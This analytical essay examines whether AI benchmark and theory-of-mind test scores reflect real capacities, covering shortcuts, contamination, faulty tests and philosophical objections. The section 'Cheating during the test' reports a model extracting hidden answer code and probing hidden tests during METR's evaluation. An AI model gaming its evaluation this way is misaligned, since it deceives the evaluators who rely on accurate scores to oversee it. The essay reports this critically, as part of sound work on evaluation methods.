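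In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about the published study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note these controls and ask for more. They take their standard from animal research, where investigators rule out simpler explanations one at a time and combine several kinds of evidence. They next want to rule out associative learning, in which a test-taker links things that have often occurred together without reasoning about beliefs.

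Kosinski drew a dilemma from his results. Either the standard tests are valid and we have to concede that the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and the tests don't measure it, in which case psychologists have to re-examine what they concluded about children. According to Ullman, Kosinski took the first option in 2023. The dilemma amounts to a charge of special pleading, because anyone who trusts the test for a six-year-old but ignores it for GPT-4 seems to be using two standards.

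### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed Kosinski's stories so that the right answer changed too. For example, he made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn regardless of the label. He tested GPT-3.5 on the new stories using Kosinski's method. Each story came with a sentence about what the character believes and a second sentence that depends on the belief less directly, such as one about which food Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, or where a man will look for the cat. The table shows the probability the model gave to the answer Ullman counts as wrong.

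| Change to the story | What the character believes | What she loves eating, or where he looks |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
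| Mark tells John beforehand that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The last change is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should think it is there, and a reader who can follow John's beliefs can also follow his. Ullman suggests that the model's training data may have included so many Sally-and-Anne stories that the model learned the pattern of someone looking where the object isn't, and applied it to both men.

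Some of the other items are weaker. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it holds either chocolate or popcorn, so no word correctly completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The measurements are also sensitive to formatting. In an earlier version of his paper, Ullman reported that the model failed the second question about the transparent bag as well. He later traced this to a stray double space in his text. The model favoured chocolate with the double space and popcorn with a single one. A space would not affect a reader who understood the story, so the slip supports his view that the model was fragile, but it also shows that a tiny error can change a published result.

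Ullman draws two conclusions, which need different evidence. The first, which is empirical, is that GPT-3.5 doesn't really pass the tests, because it fails when the stories change, so Kosinski's dilemma doesn't arise. Ullman holds that a few such failures should outweigh a high average. The second is that even if a model passed every variation, we could still deny that it has theory of mind and go on trusting the same tests for children.

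### How people do on the altered stories

The empirical argument assumes that the changes make no difference to anyone who has theory of mind, but Ullman did not test this. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people. The GPT models did badly on them, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

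That result rules out the simplest version of the argument, because if failing an altered story proved that the test-taker had no theory of mind, many adults would have none. But Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman himself, add that the models did significantly worse than people on these stories. They now recommend that researchers measure how people do on each new test instead of assuming that people get everything right.

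Hu and colleagues also offer a reason why such stories can mislead readers. Psychologists used to act out these scenes with dolls for children. A child watching sees the label along with everything else and can ignore it. In a written story, somebody has chosen to mention that Sam reads the label, and readers normally assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. Some items contain stronger hints. One about a hard drive with the wrong label introduces the label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which suggests that someone in the story is about to be confused. According to the answer key, nobody should be, because the engineer's boss has told her to ignore the label. Because developers train chatbots to be cooperative, chatbots may give such hints more weight than people do.

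### Why the transparent bag causes trouble

A model could fail the transparent-bag test for several reasons. It may have no grasp of beliefs, or it may not take into account that people can see through transparent plastic. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which by adding one missing inference at a time to the story and seeing when the answers improved. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with false labels, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about every version of each story 20 times.

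With nothing added, GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so GPT-4 was clearly following the label. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside. GPT-4 rose to 40% when the story included the character reading the label and then looking at the container. It rose to 90% when she looked and recognised what was inside, matching its score on unexpected-contents tasks in Kosinski's study. GPT-3.5 also improved, but only to 54%.

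The last addition may have helped only because it mentioned the contents again or put more words between the label and the question. Pi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with two more versions. When the character looked and recognised what the label said, GPT-4 scored 27%. When she looked and visualised what was inside, it scored 56%. The second version contains the same phrase, "what is inside", as the version on which GPT-4 scored 90%, so repeating the phrase can explain only part of the gain.

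These results count against the idea that GPT-4 was only matching the stories to ones it had seen, because it solved the repaired stories even though they resemble Kosinski's originals no more closely than the broken ones do. The results give weaker support to its defenders' possible claim that it understood beliefs and failed only because of an unrelated fact about plastic. GPT-4 improved only when the story said what the character noticed, and Pi and colleagues point out that working out what someone learns by looking is arguably part of theory of mind.

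Ullman's conclusion that the model hadn't learned anything like theory of mind still fits GPT-3.5, which scored close to chance even with the extra help, but it is too strong for GPT-4.

### Later models and the familiar plot

Ullman thought it reasonable to expect that a later model would pass his variations. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested this in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which produce a chain of thought before they answer. By then Ullman's stories had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles, for example replacing the bag of popcorn with a shoe box of toys.

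The models passed most of the altered tests. Claude got full marks on all but two kinds of alteration, and it did worse when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Without reasoning, Claude said that a man who had put toys in a shoe box and then labelled it "nike shoes" would believe the label over his own memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer. De Haan and colleagues conclude that these models already had most of what they needed and that reasoning made them use it more reliably. Since the stories were new, the models can't have memorised them, though they may have learned what kind of trick to expect from discussions of Ullman's paper.

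The two exceptions were the transparent containers and the object that sits on things instead of in them. Every model got zero on both, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the first. De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the room to see why the change matters. A simpler possibility is that the stories are unclear. In the second one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. In Ullman's version, the man looked around the room when he returned. The new version leaves this out and ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Someone who answers that he will look on the chest may be imagining the moment he walks in. De Haan and colleagues didn't test people on the stories, so nobody knows how many would have given the answer marked correct.

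Claude's summary of its own reasoning still gives Ullman some support. The summary described the flower story as a classic false-belief task, and Claude answered accordingly. If Claude recognised the plot and filled in the usual ending, it did what Ullman suspected GPT-3.5 of doing with Mark and the cat.

Older results that de Haan and colleagues take from Kim and colleagues (2025) show the same tendency on a larger scale. The benchmark, a reworded collection of Sally-and-Anne stories, scores false-belief and true-belief questions separately. With OpenAI's o3-mini set to reason for the shortest time, it got 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions right. At the longest setting it got 99.5% and 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. The extra reasoning had made it more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, whether or not she was. Anyone who saw only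 the false-belief score would have reported near-perfect theory of mind. OpenAI's o1, however, improved on true beliefs as it reasoned longer, from 37% to 49%, while staying above 95% on false ones. Without human scores on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the models' difficulty with true beliefs comes from unclear wording.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a design that a fixed habit can't beat. They took 12 stories in which one character moves an object, and wrote 16 versions of each. In half of the versions the other character sees the move and in half he doesn't, and the order in which the story mentions the two places also varies. For each version they calculated

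log P(start) − log P(end),

where P(start) is the probability that the model gives to the object's first location as the next word, and P(end) the probability for its last. The difference should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when he saw it.

Of the 41 models Trott and colleagues tested, 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models got 74.5% of the versions right and the average was 56.4%, barely better than guessing. The 613 people in the comparison group got 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Trott and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download. They left out the leading commercial systems, whose training they couldn't examine, and grant that those might do better, so the study doesn't establish whether those systems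 match people. It does show that a model can become somewhat sensitive to what a character knows by learning to predict text, though the models tested fell short of human accuracy despite training on far more text than any person will ever read.

### Whether a perfect score would settle it

Ullman's second argument doesn't depend on any of these failures. Suppose a model passes every variation anyone can think of. Kosinski's dilemma is that we must then credit the model or give up the test, but this holds only if a test is either valid for everyone or valid for no one. Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to explain why a test can be valid for some subjects and not others. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its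 forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but we needn't conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

Nobody builds language models to pass one test in this way, but Strachan and colleagues found a real case resembling the robot. One of their tests is about faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and tells her that they are horrible. Participants are asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the correct answer to this kind of question is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three main models, beat the human participants and got everything right in all but one of its 15 runs. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and the model's advantage turned out to be illusory. It apparently tended to answer that people don't know things. The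 experiment thus gave a good reason to withhold credit for a score that would have earned a person credit.

The same test that overstated another model's ability understated GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored well below people, mostly because it kept answering that it couldn't tell from the story whether Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every story right.

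Such cases show that Ullman is right that a test can be valid for people but not for a particular machine. He goes beyond them when he says that a model that passed all the variations would probably do so without theory of mind, and he gives three reasons. Children receive orders of magnitude less input than language models, so a child who passes is less likely to have absorbed the answers from examples. We also have reason to think that children and models are built differently. Finally, citing the philosopher Ned Block, he says that we consider what we know about the process behind behaviour when we judge minds. For example, we may ignore a sensor-triggered recording that tells us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same.

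The reason about training is the strongest, because researchers can investigate it. Hu and colleagues propose training models on collections of text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" to see whether theory of mind still appears. Researchers could do the same with false-belief stories, and a model that passed without ever having read one would be much harder to dismiss. The point about structure is incomplete until somebody explains which difference matters and how it lets a model pass without theory of mind. The comparison with the recording is less helpful than it seems, because we ignore the recording knowing exactly how it works, whereas Ullman himself says it's difficult to know what is inside a language model.

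No set of answers could count against the second argument as Ullman put it in 2023. He declined to publish a systematic collection of variations because he thought models would train on it and then pass, and we wouldn't find out what they had learned. But he also says that a machine could in principle have any human mental ability, including theory of mind, so he leaves room for evidence about how a model gets its answers. That separates him from the teacher who treats every good algebra paper as copied, though he doesn't say what evidence would be enough.

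His later paper with Hu and Sosa separates two questions that people confuse when they ask whether a model "has" theory of mind. The first is whether the model, given someone's action, makes the same judgement about that person's state of mind as people do. The second is whether it reaches that judgement in the same way. Most of the favourable studies address the first question, while most of the critical ones try to answer the second. Hu and colleagues think researchers should study the second.

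Hu and colleagues also describe results that would bear on the dispute. Researchers can train a model on one kind of situation and test it on another that follows the same principle. In AGENT, a benchmark they recommend, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then have to predict that she will go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it. Hu and colleagues want researchers to use models that stay fixed, because a developer can otherwise correct each failure critics publish without improving the model's reasoning. They also suggest looking inside a model for quantities that function as beliefs, desires and goals. A critic who accepts these as tests has named results that would change her mind.

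Requiring that f′ = f is still too strict a condition for having the capacity. Psychologists don't agree on what f is. Hu and colleagues list three accounts: people may apply a theory of how minds produce actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go more directly from what they see to a judgement. If nobody can say what the human procedure is, a critic who demands that a model use it can always answer that the match isn't close enough. And a machine that had learned its own general way of tracking who has seen what could work out people's beliefs, just as a machine with an unusual but general method of adding can add.

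### Looking for beliefs inside the models

A language model converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers called embeddings. Researchers can test whether embeddings contain a piece of information by training a simple program, called a probe, to extract it. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Jamali and colleagues (2023), who used stories written for experiments that recorded single neurons in people. Jamali and colleagues reported that language models' embeddings carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false, and that this information was relevant to the models' behaviour.

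Ullman's second argument leaves room for this kind of evidence, but a successful probe doesn't establish very much, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter those numbers and check that the model's answers about the character change accordingly. Hu and colleagues add that researchers who look inside a model still have to decide which internal pattern would count as representing a belief, and people who disagree about what theory of mind is will disagree about that.

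Models also seem to have information about beliefs that they don't use. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but had trouble saying what somebody should do as a result. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* found the same weakness in later models. A model with this weakness can pass Kosinski's tests and still be bad at predicting what people will do.

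People's answers also shift with the form of the question. In the study by Trott and colleagues, both people and models were more likely to name the object's old location when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it described where John looks. This may be because we tend to say that someone "thinks" something when we doubt it's true. The shift in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. The effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

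## High scores without the capacity: leaked questions, shortcuts and faulty tests

Many critics who discount a score think the system had seen the questions before, or that something in the wording gave the answers away. This kind of objection can be tested, because a system that relies on a trick should do worse once the trick stops working. Pfungst's experiments on the horse Clever Hans are the model. If Hans was reading faces rather than doing arithmetic, his answers would get worse when he couldn't see the questioner. His admirers and critics could have agreed on that experiment before anyone knew the result.

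### Cues in the questions

A shortcut is a feature of the test items that lets a system answer correctly without the capacity the test is meant to measure. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a reply to a headline in Nature, Mitchell (2024) gives the example of a system that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs. The system used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

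A test can contain a cue that the system doesn't rely on much. Researchers could crop the ruler out of the pictures and test the system again to see how far it depended on the ruler. A large drop in accuracy would confirm the objection. If accuracy barely changed, the ruler would still be a flaw in the photographs, but it wouldn't explain the score.

Some critics suspect shortcuts without naming one. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) discusses GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on its harder questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, but language models scored about the same on both. Fodor reasonably infers that the models probably work differently from people. He also takes the result as a reason to suspect superficial heuristics, but this inference is weaker. A pocket calculator multiplies 7,919 by 8,677 as easily as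 7 by 8, and its method isn't superficial. Until someone specifies the heuristic, nobody can test for it by rewriting the questions so that it no longer works.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped nobody could pass with shortcuts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the test. Its best-known item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Asked what is too large, a reader says the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. Readers seem to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers to answer correctly, and they use it without noticing.

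The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the nearer noun is right about one version and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average. The same goes for any trick that ignores the word that changes. Levesque also excluded pairs in which that word alone reveals the answer. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, for example, "they" can't mean the pills. He also ruled out asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going fast, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

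Programs did badly for several years. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six entrants got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the challenge itself, and by November another team had reached 90.1%, close to the roughly 95% that people get. Both teams took a language model already trained on a great deal of text and trained it further on pronoun problems. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques and leave the problem of understanding untouched.

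Some of the items did contain shortcuts. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner now has to get it repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model could choose "roof" from word statistics. Researchers found 37 such items among the 273 in the standard set. But these can't explain a score of 90%, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%.

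A later experiment looked for cues that human readers might miss. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense that people wouldn't be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa, a model that had sometimes scored above 80% on the real items, still got at least 60% right. If hidden cues gave away a fraction c of the answers and the model guessed the rest, its score would be

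c + (1 − c)/2,

which equals 60% when c is one fifth. On these figures, cues account for roughly 10 of the 30 points by which the model beat chance. Elazar and colleagues also blamed lenient scoring and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for all of this, the models' scores fell significantly. Their analysis covered only models with extra training on the task, so it doesn't tell us how models without that training get their answers.

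Kocijan and colleagues accept that the systems resolve the pronouns. They think they were wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense to do this because people do. They also say the items cover only a small part of common sense, with hardly anything on ethics or on crafts such as knitting. They had considered asking systems to explain their answers, but decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. Later models could often answer correctly without being able to pick the right explanation.

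The designers lowered their opinion of the test after machines had passed it, so someone could accuse them of moving the goalposts. Elazar's controls are a good defence, because they show that part of the score came from something other than common sense. The designers' wider conclusion, that these systems can't reliably use common sense, depends mainly on mistakes that language models made elsewhere. Those mistakes are valid evidence too, but only about the models of that time.

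### Leaked questions

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where researchers also publish benchmarks. As a result, a system's training data sometimes includes test questions or answers, which is called contamination. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP.

The most direct check for leaked questions is to search the training data, but developers rarely release it. An outsider can instead test whether the model recites the questions. Fodor cites a study in which GPT-4 could reconstruct data from five of seven public datasets. Reciting a question shows that a model has seen it, but not that the model needed to see it to answer correctly. A mathematics teacher may know a famous exam problem by heart and still be able to solve it from scratch. A model may also have seen a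 question it can't recite, since exposure can help without leaving a copy that anyone can extract.

Testing a model on new questions is better, because it shows how much having seen the public ones raised the model's score. Fodor's example is SciEval, a science benchmark that includes newly generated questions. GPT-4 got 65% on the public physics questions and 26% on the new ones. Fodor attributes the difference to contamination. That follows only if the new questions are no harder than the public ones, because harder questions would lower the score of a model that had seen neither set.

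In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. To match the difficulty, they checked that people solved the new problems about as often as the old ones and that the solutions took a similar number of steps. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by around ten percentage points in the worst cases, but the leading models of the time hardly dropped at all. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K also tended to drop further, as we would expect if exposure to the GSM8K problems had inflated their scores.

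So the contamination objection was right about some models and wrong about others. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many problems they had never seen, so contamination had exaggerated an ability they partly had. A critic who only points out that GSM8K is on the internet can't tell whether a particular model's score is inflated.

Changing the numbers in an old type of question may not be enough, because a model can also learn the form of a test. Fodor notes that people do too. Coaching raises their scores on IQ tests but makes those scores less useful for predicting how they will do on other tests, so psychologists advise against giving someone the same test too often. An evaluator who wants fresh questions for a machine is therefore asking for what psychologists already want for people.

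### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of software repair. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that programmers reported and resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code before the repair, and tries to fix the issue itself. Evaluators then run tests that the model hasn't seen on the changed code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found errors in both directions. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.

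The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed only those 82 would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests could have caused most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers to some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the fact that the project had added such a setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. For one task, the Google model needed only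 the ID number to do this.

Leaked solutions and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task never gives, a good programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will fail, while a model that remembers the fix will pass. The test then understates the programmer's skill and overstates the model's. Someone who had read the project's release notes would have the same advantage without cheating, but his success would mostly show that he knew the project.

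Because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, the audit was unlikely to find tests so lenient that a wrong answer passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later found some in SWE-bench Pro, and the company withdrew its earlier recommendation of that benchmark as a replacement. Engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because an incomplete repair could pass. Pass rates on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right, only 66% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 of those 80 percentage points must have come from broken ones. A second review, which combined AI agents with a human check, counted 200 broken tasks, which would lower that minimum to just under 8 points.

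### The wrong comparison group

An accurate score can still mislead because of the people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring in about the top 10% of test-takers. This became one of the best-known claims about the model.

Eric Martínez recalculated the percentile in a paper published the following year. The original estimate appeared to rely on results from February, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. They score lower than candidates as a whole. Compared with July's candidates, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

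Anyone with the score distributions can check this objection without testing the model again. It counts only against the claim that GPT-4 did better than nearly all aspiring lawyers. Martínez's percentiles give no reason to think that GPT-4 had seen the questions or used a shortcut, and a model in the middle of the group that passed has still passed.

### Cheating during the test

Some systems can run programs and open files during a test, which gives them opportunities to cheat. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating when it evaluated the model on software tasks in June. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with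 the same setup.

METR reports its results as a time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
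|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR's usual rule is to fail a model that cheats, as we would usually fail a student. This rule is better suited to withholding credit than to measuring ability, because a student who cheated might have passed honestly. Counting the attempts as successes makes the opposite mistake, since it treats getting hold of the answer as doing the task. Leaving the attempts out gave METR no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

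METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software skills were not far beyond those of its best rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Evaluators can at least check a charge of cheating against the record of what the model did. They can then close the loophole and run the task again to see whether the model can do the work without it.

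### Problems that nobody had solved

A leaked answer is a much less likely explanation for a high score when nobody is known to have had the answer. In 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, built a benchmark from 68 mathematical conjectures that were all open that August. Adamczewski and Bloom describe it in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he chose the ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

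GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved 2 of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra solved three more, including a question that Erdős had asked by 1931, in further attempts with bigger budgets and different setups, which don't count toward the benchmark score. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

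The format also addresses several other objections. Fodor had complained that an earlier benchmark, also called FrontierMath, requires only a number, so a model might reach the right one without sound reasoning. In Lean, the model has to submit the reasoning itself as its answer. The checker also rejects a proof that adds assumptions or proves a slightly different statement, and it runs where the model can't tamper with it. It can't detect mistakes in translating the conjecture into Lean. That risk is greatest for the 18 statements that AI translated, which Bloom reviewed himself.

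Contamination could still account for part of a solution, because a problem that counts as open may have an overlooked solution in an old paper. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports such a doubt about a different Erdős problem, number 281. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, though the mathematician Terence Tao found its proof "rather different". The repeated attempts are some evidence against contamination for the two problems that Astra solved within the budget. Astra solved one six times and the other four times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments for each. A model reciting a proof from memory would more likely have produced the same one every time.

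Astra is much more likely to have read the techniques and partial results from which it built its proofs. Tao treats contamination as a matter of degree, running from copying a known solution to combining known methods in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts can take a long time to work out how much of a proof is new. Experts can still work this out, because they can examine the proof itself. Human mathematicians also build on what they have read, so a critic who calls Astra's proof mere recombination, but would praise a colleague for the same proof, needs some other reason to treat them differently.

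The low score also has other possible explanations. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an AI proof, about another of Erdős's conjectures, that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. On the other hand, a fixed list of problems prevents a kind of exaggeration common in news about AI and mathematics. Developers announce the problems their systems solve and seldom say how many others they tried, whereas here we know that Astra failed on 66.

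Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from anyone and by any method. Many were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. According to the commentary *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Astra's score is still 2, because most of the 17 solutions were produced outside the benchmark's rules and budget.

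Researchers can also use problems whose solutions exist but have never been published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose problems come from mathematicians' own unpublished work. In its third round, experts graded anonymised answers to ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven and that ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine, while a system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, which makes it harder to see how much the model had borrowed.

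An open problem protects against leaks only until someone publishes a solution. No model that Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all 17 solutions appeared after that. For later models, Epoch AI says that evaluators can leave out the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. That would leave 51 problems for a model trained on text up to the end of October.

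## Objections from how the system is built

Some critics discount a passed test because of how the system works. They say that it only manipulates symbols, or only predicts the next word, and that a score can't make up for this. Good results on new questions should satisfy a critic who suspects that the system had seen the original ones, but they would not satisfy these critics. Philosophers worked out most of these objections decades before ChatGPT existed, usually by imagining a machine and asking whether it would understand anything. Critics often cite these thought experiments together, although they lead to quite different conclusions.

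### Turing's replies

In the paper that proposed his test, Turing (1950) answered several objections, including the claim that machines could do everything he had mentioned but would never do X. His examples of X include being kind, making mistakes, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it's silly to learn French. Turing thought many of those machines' limits came from their very small storage.

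This shows only that the critic has no good reason to rule out a machine doing X, not that a machine will ever do it. Turing also doubted that success at X would satisfy such critics. He expected them to find any method a machine could use "really rather base" because it was mechanical, and he suspected that their real objection was that machines aren't conscious.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made that objection openly in 1949. He said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that if only felt experience counts as proof, we can be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. Hardly anyone lives by this rule, and we politely assume that everyone thinks. Turing then imagined giving the machine an oral exam, like those teachers use to find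 out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it like a parrot. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, it says, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that Jefferson would accept a machine that could keep this up.

Turing's reply works against a critic who trusts only first-hand experience, but less well against one who says he judges people on more than their conversation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, accept that we do have more evidence about people: each of us knows that he has a mind, and sees that other people have similar bodies and behave similarly. They think that having a body like ours is probably irrelevant to having a mind, but a critic can disagree without doubting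 that other people think. Turing therefore showed that someone who accepts good conversation as enough evidence of a mind in people but not in machines has to name the difference that matters, though he didn't prove that good conversation is enough.

Some critics of machine intelligence cited mathematical results such as Gödel's theorem, which imply that for any given computer there are questions it can't answer correctly. Turing pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. Lovelace had remarked that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of his instructions.

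### Block's lookup table

Turing's test depends on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because it wrote like a machine.

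Block therefore put the view he wanted to attack in its best form, which does not rely on a judge. In this version, being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make. He then designed a machine that meets this definition without being intelligent.

Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation between a judge and a machine. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers write down all the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. An intelligent person has therefore chosen every reply in advance. Since the machine just searches a list, Block concludes that the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

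Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block's argument doesn't need the machine to be buildable, because a definition of intelligence fails if something unintelligent could meet it, even if no such thing is ever built. He establishes that behaviour doesn't entail the capacity, but he doesn't claim that computers lack intelligence.

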